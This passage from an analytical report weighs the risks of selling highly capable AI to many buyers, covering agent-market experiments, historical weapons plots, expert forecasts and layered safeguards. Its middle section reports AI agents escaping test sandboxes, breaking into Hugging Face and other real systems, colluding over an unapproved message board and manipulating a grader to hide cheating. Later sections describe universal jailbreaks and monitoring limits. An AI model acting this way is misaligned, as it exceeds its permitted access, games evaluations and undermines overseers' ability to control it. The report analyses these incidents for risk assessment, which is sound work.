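The person with the stronger agent therefore tends to do better, but only by getting a better price, and Haiku's users still bought and sold things. Eli Tyre's argument about drone fleets depends on how many extra resources would make up for having a less intelligent AI, and none of these experiments measures that.

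### Whether outcomes get worse as agents are added

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated market they built mainly at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 agents acting for customers dealt with 300 agents acting for restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, such as a plate of flautas and outdoor seating. An order was worth twice the average price of the items if it included everything the customer wanted, and nothing otherwise. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 gained $22 from a complete order and lost $18 on an incomplete one.

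GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain when the market gave each agent the three best matches for its customer. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, though the commercial models still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right menu.

Bansal and colleagues then raised the number of search results each agent saw from three to 100. Customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, though GPT-5 ran with limited reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

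The paper's abstract says performance degrades "sharply with scale", which could easily mislead someone interested in the number of buyers. The experiment increased the number of options each agent had, but not the number of agents. It shows that these models were bad at choosing from a long list, which a better model might not be.

Theory gives a stronger reason to expect trouble as agents are added, at least when they share a resource. Suppose every extra tonne of fish an agent catches this year reduces next year's total catch by three tonnes, and all the agents share that loss equally. With two agents, the one that catches the extra tonne loses 1.5 tonnes later, so it does better not to catch it. With four agents it loses only 0.75 tonnes, and with 100 only 0.03, so it gains by catching it. The GovSim result fits the idea that agents overuse shared resources, but it doesn't compare small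 groups with large ones.

Adding agents might increase conflict but reduce collusion. Two petrol stations can keep prices high more easily than 20 can, because any one of the 20 could cut its price and take customers from all the others.

To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of rival agents and keep everything else the same. None of these experiments did that.

### Agents that left their tests in 2026

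In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had made them less likely to refuse and left off some of its usual safeguards. The test was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had started selling to the public, with safeguards, earlier that month. Another was a more capable prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release and has since deactivated.

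Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents worked together to pursue goals that none could have achieved alone.

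After finding the answers, the agents studied the system that would score them and tried to manipulate it so it would not catch them cheating. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, far too many for a few people to read in six days. The investigators therefore relied on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack, to analyse the evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the investigators did not believe this agent had deceived them, but they had no way to confirm it.

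OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

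The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that it had reached a real company but kept attacking. Another suspected it was on the real internet but wrongly concluded it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This conclusion is convenient for the company, but it is reasonable for a model that had been told to break into something and believed everything around it was fake. It is less convincing for the model that knew its target was real.

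Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a million runs a day at that rate would include about 43 with a break-in. Customers' agents would probably cause far fewer, because most of them aren't doing hacking exercises, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. Still, misbehaviour too rare for a developer to notice in testing could happen often once millions of people use the model.

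Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed further escapes on the same day in August. One agent had used fake identities to plant malicious software, and another had broken into a real website. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents in the British tests ran on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

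OpenAI tightened its controls, which slowed its research somewhat. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their strongest models if the government ordered it. They cited the Hugging Face attack, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft bill was dated before anyone had disclosed the attack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, which it had ordered in June. Both policies were therefore under way before the public knew about the incidents.

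These incidents are evidence about how well developers can control their agents, but not much evidence about rivalry between buyers. The agents exceeded the limits their developers intended, but they were not fighting another customer's agents. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI all worked for one company and were taking the same test, and in Hammond and colleagues' terms, they colluded.

Hugging Face's defence was the closest thing to a fight between different owners' agents. Its security team and its own agents detected and stopped the intruders, but only after they had reached the test answers. Hugging Face used open-weight models to reconstruct what had happened. The episode suggests that defenders without the best model can sometimes contain an attack, though not necessarily before it succeeds.

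### Which parts of the competition argument have support

The argument that many buyers' AIs would end up in a disastrous contest has several steps, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Step | Closest evidence | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents serve their own users against other users | Trading and haggling experiments | Good, for small purchases |
| The stronger agent gains at the weaker one's expense | The same experiments | Good, for prices |
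| Competition pushes people to let agents act without approval | Agents' preference for the first offer they receive | Indirect |
| Agents cooperate with each other against people's wishes | The Hugging Face attack | Good, for agents with the same task |
| More holders make peace harder | Mathematical models | Untested |
| Whoever strikes first wins | None | None either way |
| An AI can improve itself in secret until it is unbeatable | None | None either way |
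| Superintelligences can make bargains that last | None | None either way |

Indirect support for the third step comes from Microsoft's market, where all the models tended to accept the first offer that arrived. This made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good one. A business that had a person approve each offer would lose most of its customers to one that let its agent answer immediately. Andrew Critch's story of companies that automate to keep up with each other depends on this sort of pressure. But the experiment involved tacos and contractors, and it shows only how such pressure could arise. It gives no reason to think that companies would go on to use up the oxygen, as they do in Critch's story.

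The evidence on whether copies of one model would side with each other is mixed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents helped each other when they had the same task, but in Anthropic's market, copies of Claude with different owners bargained against each other over a few dollars. Having the same task may matter more than being the same model. Hammond and colleagues discuss another reason an agent might cooperate with a near-copy of itself, which is that the copy will probably make the same choice it does. Such reasoning might help agents avoid wars with each other, but it might also make it easier for them to collude against their users.

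War games are the nearest thing to evidence about first strikes. In one study that Hammond and colleagues describe, AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated at times, even when they had peaceful options. This is worrying if generals plan to take advice from such models. But the first-strike argument depends on whether an attack would succeed, and a model can be too aggressive even when attacking brings no advantage.

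The message board at OpenAI shows that agents can coordinate for days through a channel that nobody approved. Secretly improving itself would be much harder for an AI, because it would need a lot of computing power for a long time and would have to avoid leaving as much evidence as the board's 70,000 messages. Nobody has reported an AI attempting this, successfully or not.

The 186 deals in Anthropic's market provide little evidence about treaties between superintelligences. Anthropic organised the exchange of goods, and the people involved were colleagues who would see each other again, so there was little opportunity to cheat. According to Hammond and colleagues, much of the research on how AIs could make binding promises to each other is theoretical.

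### Whether results from small games carry over

Some of the failures in these experiments are mistakes that hurt the agent's own user, such as getting confused by 100 search results or accepting the first offer. Better models will probably make fewer of them. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI gets better at communicating and at predicting what others will do, but they warn that conflict and collusion might get worse, because those come from the agents' goals. In the fishing example, a more capable agent still gains by taking the extra tonne unless somebody changes the rules or the agents find an agreement they can enforce.

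It is hard to say whether a superintelligence would gain more from a weaker rival than Opus gained from Haiku. There may be a limit to how well anyone can haggle over a bicycle, since the buyer can walk away. In that case, two very good agents would get similar prices, and the advantage would go to whichever user had more money or better alternatives. Present models are weak evidence about such a world because they use bargaining power so badly, while a superintelligence would presumably know exactly how much a threat was worth.

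The games also have fixed rules. An agent in Microsoft's market could search, send messages, make offers and pay, but it couldn't break into a competitor's computer. OpenAI's agents were also in a test with rules, but they left it to steal the answers. A more capable agent has more ways to get around a game's rules, so experiments that allow only legal moves may make competition look safer than it would be.

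Models may also behave differently when they think nothing is at stake. Some of Anthropic's models attacked real companies because they believed the companies were part of an exercise. A model that plays a general in a war game may likewise assume, correctly, that nobody will die, so its choices could be more reckless than in a real crisis. But the Anthropic incidents show that a model might also mistake a real crisis for a game.

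## The historical record and expert forecasts of misuse

The danger of selling a superintelligent AI to millions of people depends on how many of them would want to commit mass murder, and on whether the AI would remove whatever has stopped such people in the past.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and expertise than most people who want to kill strangers. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and one of its leaders estimated that it was worth $1.5 billion. Asahara had long predicted an apocalypse. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Apparently in response, Asahara decided to cause the apocalypse himself.

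The cult tried biological weapons first. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with former leaders, some on death row. By their account, members brewed about 450 tonnes of a liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin. They sprayed it from trucks near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases, but nobody fell ill. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. In 1993 the cult sprayed a foul-smelling anthrax slurry from the roof of one of its buildings. Some birds and pets may have died, but no people did, most likely because the cult had only a vaccine strain.

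The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work on viruses, but both weapons depended on bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

Chemical weapons did work. The cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people and making thousands ill. But Asahara had hoped to start a war between Japan and the United States and bring down the Japanese government, according to the University of Maryland's *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*. The cult had built a factory to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but closed it after an accident. It made the sarin for the subway in a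 hurry because it expected police raids.

The cult was also badly organised. Its leaders drove the trucks themselves and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Danzig's team called the police "remarkably lax", but even occasional police attention several times frightened the cult into shelving its weapons work. Shortly before the subway attack, a member who was supposed to prepare sprayers of botulinum toxin for a station chose to leave the toxin out.

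The cult stayed motivated and, as Bleek notes, kept trying after every failure. Asahara eventually decided that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax powder to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI concluded that one scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory was responsible. He killed himself in 2008, before any trial. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from, and some people still doubt that he did it.

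If the FBI is right, one man succeeded alone where a rich cult had failed. He had years of training, and his job gave him a laboratory and access to a dangerous strain. If the FBI is wrong, somebody without that access may have made the powder, and expertise would be a weaker barrier than it seems.

The sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. He or she posted small quantities and, in some of the letters, told the reader to take penicillin. Motive therefore probably limited the harm more than ability did.

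| Possible limit | Aum Shinrikyo | Anthrax letters, if the FBI is right | What a superintelligent assistant could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Strong and persistent | Perhaps not mass murder | Little, unless it persuaded its user |
| Skill | Enough for chemistry, too little for biology | Expert | Nearly everything except manual practice |
| Materials | Probably never had a dangerous strain | Available at work | It could look for suppliers, but they might refuse |
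| Organisation | Flattery, panic and a member who backed out | One person | It could replace most of the accomplices |

Aum's motive combined with the insider's skill would have been much more dangerous than either alone. People now usually acquire that skill through years of study among colleagues who might notice something wrong. An AI that did whatever its user wanted could give the skill to someone who already had the motive. Such an AI would also have told Asahara the truth about his weapons and would not have left the toxin out of the sprayers.

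### How often people try

The best data on unconventional weapons come from *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), which describes 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which people outside government sought or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mostly for ideological reasons. Of these events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, which killed at least 546 people. Only 28 of the attacks used a biological agent. Individuals accounted for 14.2% of the 593 events and formal groups for 64.4%.

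The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000. Most of the people involved had little skill in chemistry or biology, and Binder found sophisticated biological plots only among criminals with inside help. NDU Press (2018) adds that groups outside government often have few resources, which makes small attacks far more likely than large ones.

These people may have wanted larger attacks than they thought they could carry out. *An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) found that lone actors' plots were cruder, smaller and rarer than those of organisations, but also that lone actors mostly matched their ambitions to their abilities. If AI increased those abilities, some of them might attempt something worse. In Binder's data, plotters abandoned 32 plots, and in 12 of those cases they went on to plan an attack with ordinary weapons. They still wanted to attack but had lost confidence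 in the original weapon, and a patient, knowledgeable AI assistant might have persuaded them to continue with it.

Ordinary terrorism by individuals is more common. HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism* analyses 923 attacks in 64 countries from 2010 to 2024. About 28% killed someone, and the average was one death per attack. Attackers used knives most often, followed by pistols. About half of the attacks took place in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and 40% of all attacks targeted security forces. Many attackers presumably wanted to kill a soldier or police officer and had no wish to kill a whole population.

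Chatham House (2016) notes that Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, was organised, disciplined and patient, which many lone attackers are not. His manifesto recommended anthrax, though there is no evidence that he had any. An AI agent could supply the organisation and patience that other would-be killers lack.

Surveys suggest that many more people have destructive wishes than ever act on them. *Prevalence of Omnicidal Tendencies* (Jenkins, 2024) describes three studies that asked people about an imaginary button that would cause extinction. More than 11% said they would press it immediately. Fewer said they would when the extinction was wider or involved more suffering, but some still did. Pressing an imaginary button takes no effort and hurts nobody, so these answers are weak evidence of what people would do with a real weapon.

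### What these rates imply for many buyers

The N-buyers model needs a value for p, the chance that a given buyer causes a catastrophe in a given year. The table lists five estimates of p and the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe under each. The first three divide the number of past attacks or plots by the world's population over the same years. All five assume that everyone counted would have caused a catastrophe if they had owned a superintelligence.

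| Basis for p | p | 1 million buyers | 100 million buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The anthrax letters, as one attack in 35 years by anyone alive | 1 in 240 billion | 0.0004% | 0.04% |
| Individuals' plots and attacks with unconventional weapons | 1 in 2.8 billion | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| Terrorist attacks by individuals | 1 in 120 million | 0.8% | 55% |
| One in a million of the 11% who would press the button acts each year | 1 in 9 million | 10% | over 99.9% |
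| The anthrax letters, as one attack in 35 years by 180,000 geneticists | 1 in 6 million | 15% | over 99.9% |

With 100 million buyers, the yearly risk could be almost anything. The first and last rows are even based on the same attack. The first is a rate per person alive, though hardly any of those people could have made the powder. The last is a rate per experienced genetics researcher, of whom Sotos counted about 180,000. The last rate is closer to what we want to know, because a superintelligence would give its buyers the ability those researchers already have. But it is based on a single attack, which killed five people and whose culprit is disputed.

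Sotos thinks his estimate of p, the yearly chance that a person able to attack does so, is probably too low at one in a million. If all 180,000 geneticists were able to attack, that figure would mean an attack about every six years. The historical record suggests that fewer of them are able to, or that those who are able are less likely to attack than he thinks.

The chance of success also matters. If only one in 100 lone terrorists would choose mass murder, and the AI's plan worked half the time, the 55% in the third row would fall to 0.4%. But the table leaves out groups, which were responsible for most of the unconventional plots. About a dozen people in Aum's inner circle carried out its crimes, and they could have shared one AI account.

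### Uranium and encryption

Governments have been fairly successful at keeping nuclear material from private buyers. About 3% of the events in Binder's database involved attempts to get it, and no private group has exploded a nuclear bomb. Aum bought land in Australia to look for uranium, then settled for chemical weapons. Producing enriched uranium takes large industrial plants, and a thief who steals a kilogram cannot copy it. Sotos also credits decades of US efforts to prevent unauthorised launches of nuclear weapons.

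The US government had much less success with strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can read it. In the early 1990s, American law treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, a publisher printed the program's code as a book, which people abroad could scan. The government also promoted a chip that would let officials listen to encrypted calls, but hardly anyone wanted it. In 2000, the government lifted most of the export restrictions.

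A model that anyone can download resembles encryption, because its parameters are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. The chips that run it are more like enriched uranium, since only a few factories can make the best ones and large numbers are hard to hide. A developer that kept a superintelligence on its own computers could guard it like a store of uranium, though millions of customers would use it every day.

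Encryption spread without causing a disaster. It protects banking and private conversation, and it also helps criminals hide. This is weak evidence that AI would spread as safely, because encryption cannot design a virus or run a factory. The history of encryption is better evidence about whether governments can stop software from spreading than about what happens when they fail.

### Forecasting a laboratory trial

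The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which AI did not detectably help novices complete three core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

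| | Novices who would finish with the internet only | Novices who would finish with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists, who know the most about this work, made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, and this was only one trial.

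Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's result, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The answers also moved closer together, perhaps partly because respondents had seen each other's forecasts.

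Respondents then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of those with AI succeeded. Respondents evidently thought a novice would need much more than laboratory skill to cause an epidemic. But they did not expect success rates that high soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

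### The 272 experts

AI specialists gave much higher estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

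The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody took new precautions against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies took sensible, cost-effective ones. The worst level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

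| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe without new precautions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are means, and Saeri and colleagues do not give the medians, which could be very different. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%. They do report median ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, on a scale from 1 to 5. The public and users of AI had a median vulnerability of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median responsibility of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments and regulators did for most.

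The experts rated concentrated power, which restricting sales might make worse, almost as dangerous as weapons and cyberattacks.

### Why experts and superforecasters differ

A yearly outbreak risk of 0.3% adds up to about 1.5% over five years, far below the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the gap arises because the Delphi category is broader. It also covers states and autonomous weapons, and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

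But experts also give higher numbers than superforecasters when both answer the same question. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives yearly figures from a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Superforecasters' answers implied a 0.08% yearly risk of a genetically engineered pandemic, and experts' answers implied 0.58%, about seven times as high. Experts also put the chance that such a pandemic would cause human extinction at 3.9%, about 20 times the superforecasters' 0.2%. Multiplying these differences makes the experts' implied yearly risk of extinction from such a pandemic about 140 times the superforecasters'.

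People who already worry about a danger are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised their panel's estimates. Superforecasters' estimates may be too low, because they often start from how frequently something has happened before, which works well for elections and wars but badly for a technology without precedent.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

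After Aum's attacks and the anthrax letters, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. They were wrong, at least about the timing. Respondents who expected AI to help novices in the laboratory in 2025 were also too alarmed.

By contrast, forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities. In the tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

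Something similar happened in biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which most of the experts did not expect before 2030. A model had already done so by April 2025. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked a different panel a similar question months later, the median was again 0.3%. People may overestimate how much a future event would alarm them.

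Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve and overestimate how much a given model would help a beginner with physical work. With a superintelligence, underestimating the speed of progress would matter more, because physical work might no longer be much of an obstacle. None of these surveys asked what would happen if the public could buy a superintelligence. Even the most capable AI that Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine would have left half of the novices unable to finish.

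## Evidence on rules and safeguards that limit who gets what

A seller can try to stop its system from helping any customers who want to commit mass murder. But the knowledge they would need also helps doctors and engineers, so a seller that refuses every dangerous subject has much less to offer. Ideally, it would provide that knowledge for legitimate work without helping anyone do harm.

### Five layers

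A seller can check a customer's identity before opening an account, asking for as little as a credit card number or as much as a passport and a live photograph. These checks reveal little about what the customer intends to do, so someone with no criminal record will usually pass. The FBI concluded that the person behind the anthrax letters worked at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. If that is right, the culprit would probably have passed any check a company could run.

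Once a customer has access, the next obstacle is that developers train models to recognise and decline harmful requests. This training usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so the model is still able to help with those requests.

Filters are separate programs that examine the customer's requests and the model's answers. They can block an answer the model would otherwise have given. A developer can improve a filter without retraining the whole model, as Anthropic did while Fable 5 was offline in June.

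A seller that monitors use looks for patterns across many requests, often after the model has answered them. A thousand questions about thirty companies' networks may point to misuse, even if each question could be innocent on its own. If the seller finds misuse, it can close the account.

These layers depend on each other. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a criminal's attempts to get a dangerous answer, and each attempt is independent. With unlimited attempts, the criminal will eventually get one through. If each blocked attempt also has a 10% chance of making the seller close the account, the criminal's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%. If the chance of closure is 50%, it falls to about 2%. But closing an account helps only if the criminal cannot open another, which requires a good identity check.

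| Layer | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Makes it harder for banned customers to return | Nobody has to check |
| Refusal training | The model declines many harmful requests | The holder can undo it with more training |
| Filters | Block some requests and answers | Run only if the holder wants them |
| Monitoring | Can reveal misuse over days or weeks | The developer sees nothing |
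| Account closure | Stops further work | There is no account to close |

The developer of an open-weight model can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Every copy of the model keeps this protection, but it works best when the model relies mostly on its training data. A superintelligence could presumably work out much of the missing science itself. Companies that rent out chips might then be the only ones able to refuse to serve an attacker.

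### How well the layers hold

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of tests in which the institute's experts tried to defeat the safeguards of leading models. In every system they tested, they found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

Finding one has become harder, at least for some models and kinds of request. Experts needed several hours instead of minutes, about 40 times as long, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). That much work may discourage a casual criminal, but it would not discourage a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which spent years on weapons that didn't work.

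Safeguards also differ between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat the safeguards of four leading models. The estimated cost for the most secure model was over a hundred times that for the least secure. Two of the models withstood every attack FAR.AI tried.

An attacker can choose among sellers, so the safeguards that matter are the weakest ones on any model good enough for the job. A careful company's safeguards protect the public only from what its own model can do and its competitors' models can't. If only one company had a superintelligence, that gap could be very wide, and the company's safeguards would matter a great deal.

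These tests measure how well safeguards withstand people who are trying to defeat them. Ordinary users may not notice the safeguards at all. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study of novices, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, which has both helpful and harmful uses. The figure is self-reported, and the models are now out of date. Much of the information was presumably ordinary biology that no seller would want to block. Still, the finding is evidence against the assumption that safeguards kept novices from learning much in 2025.

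Tighter filters would stop more attackers but also block more honest customers. If ten of a seller's 10 million customers are planning an attack, a filter that flags 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else will flag about ten attackers and 100,000 honest people. At ten minutes per case, one employee would need about eight working years to review them all, and might still be unable to tell an honest chemist from a poisoner.

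In June Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of a model with Mythos's hacking abilities. Safeguards had to be precise as well as strong, but the filters on Fable 5, which went on sale a week later, gave up much of that precision.

A superintelligence might be a much better filter than today's programs, because it could understand what a customer was really trying to do. But attackers might have help from an open-weight model that is nearly as capable. The filter would also have to be trustworthy, because a misaligned one could let through whatever suited its own aims.

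### Access for people the seller trusts

Filters are least useful when an honest customer and a criminal would make the same request. For example, a security team and a thief might both look for the same flaw in a company's software, whether to fix it or to break in. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic's public models therefore block most work of this kind. Customers who need to do such work can apply for one of three tiers of access, which Anthropic introduced in October.

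| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Work it unlocks | Studying malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
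| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier includes the Mythos models. In April an individual could not buy a place in Project Glasswing, but an independent researcher with a paid subscription can now apply for Defense Access. Glasswing's members are moving to the Specialized tier, where Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

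Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* lists the rules. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved customers do to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access whenever it sees policy violations. No tier permits extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data.

Organisations must also replace their access keys at least every seven days, and Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys in mid-December. This rule addresses a real weakness, since the activist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys for a month. But it applies only to customers in the programme, and thieves can also steal keys from other customers.

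Honest users lose some privacy and time, and some cannot get the access they need. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of its work. A talented newcomer may not meet these requirements. Reviews for the Red Team tier were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Anthropic warns that approved customers will still have some requests refused.

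OpenAI has offered trusted access since February. In September, as it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, it said the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would at first be able to use its strongest hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Only businesses can apply for Red, which covers advanced security tests. Blue does not loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so an independent researcher gets fewer refusals only on weaker models. Anthropic is less restrictive, since its lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2.

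Under OpenAI's rules, a purchase or contract does not guarantee access, and customers may not resell it. A rich person with no security work to do should therefore get no more access than anyone else.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how selective access gives AI companies a new kind of power over other people's security, because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Lawmakers and others complained that Anthropic's Glasswing project could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage by limiting how members shared what they found. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic then changed its policy to let members share important findings outside the project.

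Trusted access works for computer security partly because the defenders belong to a recognisable profession, with employers, certificates and published work that a stranger can check. There is no obvious equivalent for superhuman persuasion or business strategy. A charity, a political party and a swindler might all want the same help, and a company that chose among them would be helping to decide who wins elections or markets.

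### What defenders do with a head start

Giving defenders a model first helps only if they fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. Glasswing's partners found many flaws, but six months after the project began, Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

One problem is that AI finds flaws faster than people can deal with them. The volunteers who maintain free software and the people who protect power grids and water systems are severely short of staff and money. Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects and is sending engineers to help protect infrastructure. Both should help, but the need for them also shows that a head start is of little use to defenders who lack the staff and money to act on it.

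In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell security products and stand to gain from such warnings. But the letter's timeline is consistent with Anthropic's June forecast of how soon other companies would have models like Mythos.

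In a harder case, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods the internet relies on for security. They found the flaws while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so a software patch can't remove them. Organisations have to switch to newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, which use different mathematics and don't have these flaws.

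The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also tightening security around their most capable models and adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They say the public faces no immediate threat.

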